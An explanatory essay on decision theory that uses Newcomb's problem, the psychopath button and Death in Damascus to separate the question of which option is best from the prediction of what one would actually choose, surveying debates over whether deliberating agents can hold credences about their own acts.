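# Should a thought experiment about choice be answered with the best option or with what one would really do?

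## The different questions a thought experiment can ask

A thought experiment is an imagined case that philosophers use to test a principle. In decision theory, which studies how a person ought to choose given what she believes and wants, the case usually ends with a question like "What do you do?" Some people respond by working out which option is best. This answers the *decision question*, "What should I do?", which the reasons for and against each option settle. Others try to say honestly which option they would actually take. They are answering the *prediction question*, "What would I do?", and only evidence about how they behave can settle it.

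The difference between the best option and what one would really do usually matters little, because people mostly expect to do what they think best. It starts to matter when a person expects not to do what she thinks best, and it matters more when somebody else has predicted her choice and set the outcomes according to that prediction. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

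### Newcomb's problem

A person faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Nothing she does now can change the contents, and she knows all of this.

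| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column. But nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

Two theories of rational choice divide over the case. On evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the option one would be happiest to learn one had chosen. On causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the option whose effects are best in expectation. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, writes the two in a form that shows how little separates them. Let K stand for a possible state of the things the act cannot influence, here the contents of the opaque box. Then:

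- EDT's value for an act = the sum, over every K, of Pr(K given the act) × the worth of that act in K
- CDT's value for an act = the sum, over every K, of Pr(K) × the worth of that act in K

The only change is in the probabilities. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, assume, and suppose that the person cares only about money. EDT then gives:

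- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

To apply CDT, let q be the person's credence (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) that the million is already there. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which simplifies to q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the predictor's accuracy makes no difference to what CDT recommends.

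On EDT, the predictor's accuracy does matter, but it only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. If p is the chance that the predictor foresaw the choice correctly, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000, which means p must be above 0.5005. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, states the condition more generally, saying that the probability of the million given one-boxing must exceed its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, concludes that Newcomb cases need nothing fantastic and that people could really set them up.

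"Right 90% of the time" can mean two things. The calculations use the probability of the prediction given the choice. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with observing that this is different from the probability of the choice given the prediction. Suppose the predictor labels 80 of 100 people as two-boxers and 20 as one-boxers, and 90% of each group choose as predicted. Then 26 people take one box, but only 18 of them (69%) find the million, even though the predictor is right about 90% of the people.

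The two sides disagree about which probabilities a chooser should use, not about the arithmetic. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the two-boxer's case with an imagined friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The chooser knows this in advance, yet under evidential decision theory (EDT) the chooser should do the opposite. One-boxers reply by pointing to the record of past players and asking whether one would rather join those who took one box or those who took both. Neal, who sides with the two-boxers, notes that fifty-seven years of this debate have produced no consensus.

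### Four questions in one

Suppose Marta accepts EDT and judges one-boxing best. But she has never walked away from money in front of her, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that she will take both boxes. Her friend Paul accepts CDT, and he expects to take both boxes because he thinks he should.

"What do you do?" could be asking either of them for at least four things.

| Question | Marta | Paul |
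|---|---|---|
| Which option is best? | One box | Both boxes |
| Which option would I in fact take? | Probably both boxes | Both boxes |
| Which would I be glad to learn I had taken? | One box | One box |
| What sort of chooser is it best to be, before the prediction? | A one-boxer | A one-boxer |

The two give nearly the same answer when asked only what they would do, although they disagree outright about what a person in that position ought to do. They also agree about which option they would be glad to learn they had chosen, but it is not the one they say they would choose. So a bare answer of "one box" or "both" is hard to interpret without knowing which question the speaker thought she was answering.

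### Deciding and predicting

Hieronymi (2026), in the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, explains why the first two rows of the table can differ. A player may believe that she will lose her match because she has noticed that her opponent is better. Anyone else could use that evidence to reach the same view of her prospects. Or she may believe it because she has decided to throw the match, for whatever reasons she thinks favour losing. She expects to lose in both cases, but in the first she has answered the question whether she *will* lose, and in the second the question whether *to* lose. Different reasons bear on each question. Hieronymi thinks this difference in reasons explains what other philosophers use two "standpoints" to explain, one for observing oneself and one for acting.

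Predicting what one will do is different from deciding to do it, however strong the prediction. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but to walk intentionally she still has to decide to. In deciding, she will think about the reasons to walk, not about how likely she is to do it.

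Marta bases her 80% estimate on how she has behaved around visible cash. Paul could use the same history to predict her choice, but it doesn't show that the extra $1,000 is worth taking. She bases her judgement in favour of one-boxing on the sums above, which don't predict what she will do when the money is within reach.

Suppose she reports her forecast as if it were her verdict and says "I'd take both." A listener collecting opinions on the problem will group her with Paul and count a convinced one-boxer as a supporter of CDT. The same confusion can also harm her own deliberation. If she thinks "I'm going to take both anyway, so that settles it," she treats evidence of her weakness as a reason to give in. Hieronymi, following Sartre, counts this as bad faith, because the person pretends that the prediction has settled the matter without her, when whatever she does on purpose will still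 be her decision.

The opposite mistake is to report the verdict as a forecast. Marta says "I'd take one box", and a friend who believes her concludes that she has a 90% chance of the million. But Marta puts her chance of one-boxing at only 20% and of two-boxing at 80%, so the probability that the million is there is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, and her expected winnings are about $260,800. That figure would be useful to someone thinking of lending her money, but it is not the EDT value of either option, and she can't use it to choose between them.

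Predictions can still inform decisions. The player who expects to lose anyway might decide to throw the match and save her strength, and Hieronymi sees nothing wrong with that. The prediction is one of the facts that bear on what to do. The problem in Marta's case, on this account, is that she expects to take one option but would have herself take another. Hieronymi calls this an ordinary kind of weakness of will, and thinks that being foreseeable makes it no more puzzling.

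However, her prediction, "I'd take both", could come true in two ways. She might take both boxes while still believing that taking one is best. Or seeing the boxes might convince her, at least for the moment, that Paul's argument is right. In that case she would be acting on her judgement at the time, and she would have predicted a change of mind.

### Good news and good choices

The question in the third row of the table is how good an act would be as news. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes one way to bring this out, which is to imagine waking up after the choice with no memory of it and ask what one would like to hear. Marta and Paul each hope to hear that they took one box, since a person who took one box is almost certainly rich.

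Paul is not contradicting himself. The same paper quotes a 1999 book by James Joyce, a defender of CDT, who separates an act's *auspiciousness*, its value as news, from its *efficacy*, its value as something to choose. Joyce is happy to grant that acts have both. People feel torn over Newcomb's problem, on his account, because of "auspiciousness pulling one way and efficacy pulling the other", and all that CDT requires is that efficacy should win when the issue is how to act. (The paper's own experiments suggest that two-boxers without training in philosophy do not draw this distinction.)

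For Marta the two values cannot differ, because under EDT they are the same value. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory, held that there is no real difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, since, in a phrase Gallow quotes, "you make the news". Marta is therefore applying her theory when she moves from "I'd be glad to learn I had taken one box" to "one box is best", whereas Paul would be abandoning his if he did the same. So if Paul admits that he would love to find he had taken one box, a one-boxer who treats this as a concession has mistaken an answer about news for an answer about choice.

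Schmidtz and Wright retell a case of Nozick's that makes the separation look more natural. Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a heritable disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards academic work. Joe would rather be an academic, but choosing athletics would be a welcome sign that he is the other man's son. His choice cannot change who his father was, and Nozick thought it would be wild to choose on that basis.

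### The best choice and the best sort of chooser

Both friends think it is best to be a one-boxer if one can become one before the predictor makes its prediction. Schwarz, on his blog, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing at that stage should do so. CDT also recommends the commitment, because it causes the box to be filled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal theorist can say that cultivating a disposition to one-box is rational, although one-boxing itself is not.

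Once the predictor has finished, the question of which disposition is best and the question of which boxes to take can have different answers. Paul can regret that he never trained himself to take one box and still take both today. If he acted on the argument "it is best to be a one-boxer, therefore I should take one box", he would give up $1,000 for an effect his choice can no longer have.

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why, if they are so clever, they are not rich. Lewis answers that two-boxers like him never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports this with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed man who always takes one box grows rich because of his eye color, and he forgoes $1,000 every month by leaving the other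 box. The case shows that people can do well because of their opportunities rather than their decisions. The reply is a good one, but Lewis did not think it would persuade anyone who starts from EDT, and he called the result a standoff.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) shows how the calculation changes when the question is about choosers. Suppose an official could decide which theory people follow, through schooling for instance. If people's beliefs are accurate and the predictor is good enough for EDT to favour one box, CDT leaves people richer only if following it, rather than EDT, raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With Newcomb's sums that ratio is 0.001, the same threshold as in Lewis's condition, but Lewis's condition concerns how strongly the choice *indicates* the contents of the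 box, while Sjölander's concerns how far a person's theory *causes* the prediction. A predictor who used only age, sex and education might easily exceed Lewis's threshold and still fall below Sjölander's, since teaching somebody a new theory would change none of those.

Marta already accepts EDT, but this may not have helped her, because how she chooses depends on her habits as well as her opinions. A predictor who reads her habits will probably leave her box empty, and to prevent that she would have had to change them before the prediction.

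### Why the forecast is in dispute

All this might suggest that a person deciding what to do should ignore the forecast of her own choice. In Newcomb's problem, CDT seems to support this. Marta thinks she is 80% likely to take both boxes, and on that forecast CDT values taking one box at $260,000 and taking both at $261,000. If she thought it only 20% likely, the values would be $740,000 and $741,000. The forecast changes both values by the same amount, so taking both boxes still ranks higher.

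In other cases, a forecast of one's own choice affects what one should choose. In one that Gallow discusses, Death has predicted whether a traveller will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in the city he predicted. The surer she becomes that she is going to Aleppo, the more likely it is that Death is there, and past a certain point, according to CDT, she should go to Damascus instead. Forecasts of later choices can matter just as much. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in ethics, is invited to write a review. He has strong reason to write it but knows he never will, and Hieronymi thinks he had better decline the invitation because of that forecast. Philosophers disagree about whether people can forecast a choice while they are still deliberating about it.

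Some writers give a person's forecast of her own choice a role even in Newcomb's problem. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that once a person thinks she will take both boxes, the only aim she can offer in defence is to get more than she would by taking one, and that this aim cannot justify the choice. Some defenders of EDT instead use self-knowledge to support taking both boxes. Marta already knows that she leans towards both. If the predictor picked up only that leaning, she will learn nothing more about the opaque box from her actual choice, and EDT too will favour taking both. Gallow doubts that this always works, since people cannot always observe their own leanings and may not know how those leanings turn into choices. Where it does work, Marta's self-knowledge reverses her initial judgement.

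## Predicting a choice while making it

*Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (White, 2020) describes a man who comes into some money and says he will gamble it away. When his friend lists better uses for it, he agrees that they are better. He explains that he is not recommending gambling, only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. White thinks something is wrong with the man's attitude, because he treats his own conduct as a matter for speculation when it is his to decide.

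His exact mistake is harder to identify, since his forecast may well be accurate. Philosophers who distrust such forecasts have made at least three claims, which are easy to confuse. One is that a person who is still deciding *cannot* assign a probability to each of her options. Another is that she can, but it would be *irrational* to do so. A third is that she may assign these probabilities, but they give her *no reason* to choose the option she thinks most likely. The third claim could be true even if the other two are false.

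Marta is lying in bed one morning, deciding whether to go for a run. She has stayed in bed on seven of the last ten mornings like this one, so she thinks she is 70% likely to stay in bed today. That figure is her *act credence*, the probability a person gives to choosing an option while still deciding.

According to Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, Marta should not assign a probability to running today while she is deciding whether to run. Levi's slogan for their view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of it. On the weak thesis, a person who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi applies both only to the choice a person is making now, so Marta may estimate how likely she is to run next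 Tuesday, and her flatmate may estimate how likely Marta is to run today.

### A bet on staying in bed

Spohn and Levi both start from a way of measuring belief that Frank Ramsey developed in the 1920s. Ramsey treated the strength of a belief as the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, and measured it with bets. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely should be willing to pay up to $7 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains, and to sell the same bet for $7 or more. The price divided by the prize, here 0.7, is her *betting rate*, which on this approach is also her credence.

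Spohn argues that the method fails when people bet on their own acts. Suppose a run is worth $4 more to Marta than staying in bed, and her flatmate offers her bets that pay if she stays.

| Price | Prize if she stays in bed | Net gain | Betting rate | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | $5 | 0.67 | Take the bet and stay |
| $4 | $6 | $2 | 0.67 | Refuse and get up |
| $90 | $100 | $10 | 0.90 | Take the bet and stay |

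The first two bets, which use the figures in Rabinowicz's reconstruction of the argument, offer the same odds, but Marta should take one and refuse the other. She can win a bet on staying in bed by lying still, so all that matters to her is whether the net gain is more than $4, the amount by which she prefers the run. The last bet would be a bad one if it were on something she couldn't control, such as rain. Somebody who was 70% sure of rain would expect to lose $20 by paying $90 for a $100 bet on it. Marta's betting therefore shows what she wants rather than what she expects. Spohn concludes that she has no betting rate for staying in bed, and therefore no probability for it either.

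Rabinowicz replies that this assumes Marta is certain to do whatever pays best once she has placed the bet. Betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it. If she might pay the $90 and then go running because she feels guilty, she has good reason to hesitate.

Hájek (2016) also makes a more general reply in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. A bet can be a poor measure of someone's confidence even when that confidence exists. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would still be awake at five in the morning, and his confidence would collapse. The bet would change the confidence it was meant to measure, but he was confident before anyone mentioned money.

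Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could reveal Marta's credence without changing it. She agrees to a price for a $10 bet on staying in bed without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell it, so the deal gives her no new motive to stay or go. At $7 she expects to break even either way. At $5 she would expect to gain $2 as the buyer but lose $2 as the seller. If she is guarding against the worse case, she will therefore accept only $7, which matches her credence of 0.7. Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never this ignorant about which side of a deal they will get, so the arrangement is no practical test, but it does give an act credence some connection to betting.

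Whether Marta *can* have an act credence therefore depends on what a credence is. If it is by definition a disposition to accept ordinary bets, she has no act credence about this morning. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, accept that result for Ramsey's model but point out that the model is easy to extend. Suppose Marta's phone tracks her habits and estimates a 70% chance that she will stay in bed. If we count the phone's estimate as hers wherever she has none of her own, then Marta and her phone together have an act credence. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is over which of these states should be called an act credence.

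The claim that people cannot predict a choice while making it looks false if predicting means having an opinion, in the everyday sense, about how likely something is. Hájek notes that while he is still choosing his wine, he can judge himself more likely to order red than to order red followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. Marta can make similar comparisons from her bed.

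### Levi's case against having one

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, does not say that act credences are impossible, or even that they are incoherent on their own. He thinks that a person should not use them in deliberation, and he has a betting argument of his own for this. Let the flatmate now offer Marta $10 if she *gets up*, at a price of P. Levi treats the bet and the run as a single choice with four options. Counting an ordinary morning in bed as worth nothing, their values are:

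| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Gets up | $14 − P | $4 |
| Stays in bed | −P | $0 |

For any price up to $10, getting up and taking the bet is at least as good as anything else she could do. So she should be willing to pay the full $10, which makes her betting rate 1. If that rate is also her credence, she must be certain that she will get up, whatever she did on the last ten mornings.

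Levi then applies his version of the weak thesis, that an option is open to a person only if she does not rule out taking it. Marta has just become certain that she will get up, so staying in bed is no longer open to her. The same reasoning would apply to every decision, so only the best options would ever be open, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing left to exclude. Levi avoids this result by dropping the assumption that Marta has an act credence.

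Rabinowicz objects that a person willing to do two things together may not be willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure he will swerve. Similarly, Marta shouldn't pay $10 for a bet that returns at most $10 unless she is sure of getting up. Levi answers that his example leaves no room for such doubts, because "take the bet and get up" is a single option under her control. That is fair if she makes both choices at once. But then the $10 is what she would pay for the bet as part of a choice that includes getting up, and it is hard to see how that could measure how likely she thought she was to choose to get up.

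Hájek rejects other steps. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, and Marta has plenty of evidence that she might not. Being certain that one won't do something also doesn't make one unable to do it. Somebody who has firmly settled on the red wine could still order the white.

Spohn has a simpler argument, which Levi shares. When people choose, they compare how good the options are and take the one they like best, however likely they thought they were to take it. Act credences play no part in the choice, so there is no point in attributing them to anyone.

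Even if predicting her own choice were useless to Marta while she decides, it would not be irrational. As Rabinowicz points out, she still has her evidence about the last ten mornings when she begins to think about whether to get up, so she has no reason to discard a conclusion she drew from it. The prediction might even be useful. If an option looks unattractive and she is very unlikely to choose it anyway, she can spend less time thinking about it.

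Discarding the estimate would also mean giving up other beliefs that depend on it. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq when he knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he is barred from assigning a probability to going to Iraq, he is also barred from assigning one to her worrying.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that such gaps are harmless. Before lunch, their detective Marple is 75% sure that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% sure, but she has no new figure yet. People who take time to think are often between opinions like this, and Liu and Price see deliberation about what to do as another instance. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who finds gaps in a person's credences intolerable, but it does not show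 that Marta would be irrational to keep her 70% as a working estimate until she has made up her mind.

### What Levi and Joyce agree on

James Joyce, the defender of CDT who separated an act's value as news from its value as a choice, is one of Levi's best-known opponents. In passages that Liu and Price quote, he says that deliberation "mandates" prediction rather than crowding it out, because a person's beliefs about her own decisions can be self-fulfilling. If Marta becomes convinced that she will decide to get up, that conviction helps get her up. As the run starts to look better to her, she grows more confident that she will choose it, and when she is certain, she has decided.

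Joyce therefore thinks that Marta is free to set her record aside. While she deliberates, her belief about what she will do need not fit the evidence she had beforehand, because whatever she comes to believe will supply its own evidence. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he relies on this freedom to argue that Newcomb problems are genuine counterexamples to EDT.

Liu and Price doubt that Joyce and Levi really disagree. Joyce counts an intention, even a half-formed one, as partly a belief about what one will do. Ramsey and Levi don't count an intention as a belief at all, and they hold that a prediction has to rest on independent evidence. Once we allow for this difference, both sides accept that Marta doesn't decide whether to get up by consulting her record.

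Liu and Price trace this agreement to *transparency*, a philosophical idea they take from work by Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are about to do, you normally think about what would be best to do. Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast whose landlady asks each morning whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He can answer both questions, though his forecasts are always wrong. After a week she loses patience and asks whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order toast today. While he is still making up his mind, the second question seems only to repeat the first.

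Joyce says that a person who is deliberating may ignore the evidence about what she will do. Liu and Price go further and think she has no choice but to ignore it, because by deliberating she has stopped treating her act as something to find evidence about.

### Certain but undecided

Hieronymi's cases of confident prediction challenge both this stronger claim and the weak thesis. Most of the literature is about people who expect to act badly, but Hieronymi considers people who confidently expect to do what they have good reason to do. Someone may be certain that she will take a job or marry her partner, on the same grounds as her best friend, who knows what she cares about and what she will find convincing. She still has to decide to do it, and it would be unreasonable of her not to.

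Hieronymi thinks the opposite view confuses being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. Suppose a patient has a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in her deciding whether to develop the illness. The marriage, by contrast, is certain, but only because the person is certain of her own decision, and it would not happen without that decision. For someone who is deciding, the future has to be "open" only in the sense that it depends on her decision.

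An obvious objection is that such a person has already decided, and is certain only because she has. Hieronymi responds by imagining someone whose prediction does not come from weighing the reasons herself. This person is wondering whether to adopt a child, and a trusted friend is confident that she will. She believes the friend, and admits, "Yes, I know I will." But the decision is momentous, and she hasn't made it, because she does not yet see the reasons in the way the friend expects her to. She can keep deliberating without giving up her belief. As she gradually comes to see the reasons for adopting, she will if anything trust the prediction more, because her friend evidently knows her well.

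In another of Hieronymi's examples, a woman who has trouble keeping up her morning walks pays neuroscientists to ensure that she decides at 7:30 each morning to go for a walk. One cold morning, shortly before 7:30, she decides to stay on the couch with her coffee. She still expects the neuroscientists to change her mind, and at 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk." Hieronymi sees no need to suppose that the woman lost confidence in them just before deciding to walk.

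Levi could say that the prospective mother no longer has a real choice, since she has ruled out the alternative. But she can still decline to adopt, and she still has reasons to weigh. Liu and Price allow that a person may keep a record of an earlier credence while she deliberates, if it no longer plays its normal role. But the friend's prediction seems to be more than a record, because the prospective mother can plan around it and her confidence in it responds to new evidence while she is deciding. If the case is possible, a person can sometimes deliberate about an act while still treating it as something to find evidence about.

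### Resolving against the odds

People can be comfortably confident about their choices when they expect to do the right thing, but Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, is more concerned with people who are trying to do something hard. She borrows a case from Berislav Marušić in which a woman is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If the woman believes she will succeed, she goes against her evidence. If she believes she will probably fail, it is not clear how she can sincerely resolve to run. Yet people make such resolutions when they marry or try to give up smoking, and Vavova complains that Hájek does not address them.

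She compares this runner with another who trains reliably but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the runners should think about their own chances differently, because the first can keep up her training, while the second has no control over the lottery. If the first runner treats her record like a lottery, she is mistaken about what she controls and may bring about her own failure.

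So Vavova gives up the claim that deliberation rules out prediction and defends the weaker claim that it complicates prediction. The runner can estimate how likely she is to keep training, and she would be foolish to ignore that estimate. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can find support and avoid making the attempt during a stressful month. She can take the low odds as evidence that quitting is difficult without concluding that it is out of her control or that she should not try.

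This is more plausible than the original thesis, and it fits Marta well. It is less clear how likely the runner should think she is to succeed. Vavova sketches two possible answers. The runner might rate her chances above 30% because the outcome is up to her, or she might keep the 30% estimate but hold it less firmly. But the first answer overlooks that keeping her earlier resolutions was also up to her, and she kept only 30% of them.

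### "I will probably stay in bed, so I should"

None of these arguments shows that Marta is irrational to think, as she lies in bed, that she will probably stay there. Her estimate of 70% is reasonable given the last ten mornings. She would be wrong to refuse to revise it as she kept thinking, or to take it to mean that she could no longer get up.

Concluding that she *should* stay in bed is a different matter. Joyce, who insists that people need beliefs about their own acts, calls reasoning from "I am likely to A" to "I should A" "always fallacious". To block this reasoning, he requires only that the probability of an act play no part in working out the value of that act or any other.

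Liu and Price explain the absurdity of the inference by transparency. While a person deliberates, her view of what she will do comes from her reasons, so she can't also use it as one of them. That explanation doesn't cover the prospective mother, whose prediction comes from her friend, but the inference is no better in her case. The friend's confidence may suggest that she hasn't yet appreciated some good reasons for adopting, but she would still have to find out what they are.

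The fallacy is easier to see if Marta has a neighbour who is just as tired, would enjoy the run just as much and has the same day ahead, but who got up on seven of the last ten mornings. If a high probability of doing something were a reason to do it, Marta would have a reason to stay in bed and the neighbour would have a reason to get up, even though the run is worth the same to both of them. Worse, any leaning would justify itself. Once Marta leaned slightly towards staying in bed, she would be more likely to stay, which would give her more reason to stay, which would make her even more likely to do so.

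Facts about a prediction can be reasons for a choice. Marta may have bet that she would stay in bed, or told her flatmate that she would and now want to be proved right. Liu and Price point out that in the second case her reason is that she made the prediction, not that it is probable. In some decisions, what a person is likely to do also bears on what her options would cause, and Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, agrees that she must then take it into account.

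Suppose someone asks Paul what he would do if he found $200 in the street with nobody around, and he says, "I'd probably keep it." His answer may be honest and accurate, but by itself it doesn't support keeping the money. It helps to ask him why. He might say that he has always kept money he found, which is evidence only for his prediction. Or he might say that the owner couldn't be traced, which is a reason to keep the money, and would be just as good a reason if he expected to hand it in.

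## When expecting to choose an option changes its value

Paul's forecast that he would keep the $200 gave him no reason to keep it, because the money would buy just as much whatever he expected to do. In other choices, expecting to take an option is evidence about what taking it would cause. If people can have act credences, the value of such an option under CDT depends on how likely the chooser thinks she is to take it.

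### The psychopath button

The best-known example comes from *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005). Suppose Paul, who accepts CDT, can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live alongside them than die. He is confident that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it would therefore be a strong sign that he is already a psychopath, though it can't turn him into one.

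Say that pressing is worth +10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and that leaving the button alone is worth 0. He puts his chance of being a psychopath at 95% given that he presses and 5% given that he doesn't. If p is his credence that he will press, then:

- Chance that he is a psychopath = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p
- CDT's value for pressing = 10 × (0.95 − 0.9p) − 90 × (0.05 + 0.9p) = 5 − 90p

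| Paul's credence that he will press | Chance that he is a psychopath | CDT's value for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | +5 |
| 1% | 5.9% | +4.1 |
| 5.6% | 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 23% | −13 |
| 50% | 50% | −40 |
| 100% | 95% | −85 |

Paul first thinks that he would never press such a button. He is therefore probably not a psychopath, and pressing looks like a good idea. But if this persuades him, he has to take seriously the possibility that he will press, and once he is more than about 5.6% confident that he will, the value of pressing is negative. If he then firmly decides against pressing, he can again be confident that he is not a psychopath, and the value of pressing goes back up to +5.

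Trusting in his own rationality won't help Paul. Schwarz points out in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that if pressing were the rational choice and Paul knew he was rational, he would know he was going to press. He could then no longer believe that he was unlikely to be a psychopath, and that belief was his reason for pressing.

Egan asks readers to put themselves in the chooser's place and answer, "Would you press the button?" He also asks whether they would think themselves irrational for not pressing it. He is combining a prediction question with a decision question, and in this case a follower of CDT must answer the prediction question before she can work out what to do. If she is sure that she would never press, that prediction makes pressing worth +5.

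### Death in Damascus

The choice between Aleppo and Damascus comes from an old story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes their version. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because his appointment book had them meeting in Aleppo.

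To turn the story into a decision problem, suppose the man knows that Death wrote the appointment weeks ago, using a prediction that is 99% reliable whichever city he chooses. If he is 80% sure that he will go to Aleppo, the chance that Death is waiting there is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 79.4%. On CDT he should then stay in Damascus. But if he becomes 80% sure that he will stay, the chance that Death is in Damascus is 79.4% by the same calculation, and he should go to Aleppo. Each city looks worse the more he expects to be in it, and they look equally good only when he thinks he is equally likely to choose either.

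Leaving the button alone is always worth 0 to Paul, but the man in Damascus has no option whose value stays fixed. In Newcomb's problem, no forecast changes which option ranks higher.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, makes the choice uneven by adding a small penalty for travel. Surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. Under CDT, the two cities are now equally good when the chance that Death is in Aleppo is 45%, which happens when the traveller is about 45% confident of fleeing. (Khan gives 47.4%, but these payoffs do not balance there.) The penalty moves the balancing point, but the choice is still unstable.

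### Do these cases refute CDT?

Egan thinks Paul's case shows that CDT is wrong. He holds that when someone has two options, it is irrational to take the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Paul would be doing that if he pressed the button, so Egan thinks he should not press it. Yet CDT recommends pressing, because pressing has the higher value when calculated from Paul's initial beliefs. Egan had been a causal decision theorist himself, but he does not go back to EDT, which he also thinks is refuted. He says he wishes he had another theory to offer. The main weakness of his position as advice is that it gives a verdict on the button without a general method for reaching it.

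Armendt replies that Egan misdescribes CDT as holding the chooser's initial beliefs fixed, when it requires her to use her current beliefs. Armendt makes this point with another of Egan's examples, in which Mary, a good shot, is thinking of shooting her rival, but most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Shooting looks best to Mary while she thinks she probably won't shoot. Once she is inclined to shoot, she should think she would probably miss, and CDT then favours holding back.

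Armendt suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping deliberation after one step. If Mary went one step further, she would notice that a person who holds back probably has no lesion, and shooting would look good again. This correction is fair, but it does not remove everything Egan objects to. If Paul has to act immediately, while only 1% confident that he will press, he should still press according to CDT, and Armendt accepts the equivalent result for Mary.

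Other writers accept that Paul should press the button. Both *Smokers and psychos* and *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* argue that anyone who accepts CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem has no good reason to reject its answer here. A two-boxer already thinks that a choice can be terrible news and still be right. However, a two-boxer still prefers taking both boxes after deciding to do so, whereas Paul, once he had decided to press, would prefer not to.

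Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has another argument that CDT is committed to pressing Egan's button, and Schwarz sets it out and answers it. In this argument, button A is Egan's button. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but it charges a small fee, and pressing it is no sign of being a psychopath.

- If Paul can press B or do nothing, he should press B.
- If he must press either A or B, he should press A on CDT, because the psychopaths will die either way and A saves him the fee.

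A is therefore better than B, and B is better than nothing, so it seems that A must be better than nothing. Schwarz replies that A's value depends on which options Paul has. When Paul must choose between A and B, he can see that he will press A, because B would be worse. He therefore becomes confident that he is a psychopath, which makes A worth −85 on the figures above. When he can do nothing instead, he has no such reason to expect that he will press A. Ahmed's comparison works only if Paul's beliefs about himself stay the same when his options change, but those beliefs should change too.

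Some of the resistance to pressing may also come from caution. Solomon suggests in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that risk aversion could make the button less embarrassing for defenders of CDT. Even if Paul is certain that he won't press, he sees pressing as a gamble with a 95% chance of +10 and a 5% chance of −90. The gamble averages +5, but a cautious person might turn it down. If Paul is that cautious, he can decide not to press without wanting to change his mind. He would need a version of CDT that allows for caution, since the standard version uses only the average.
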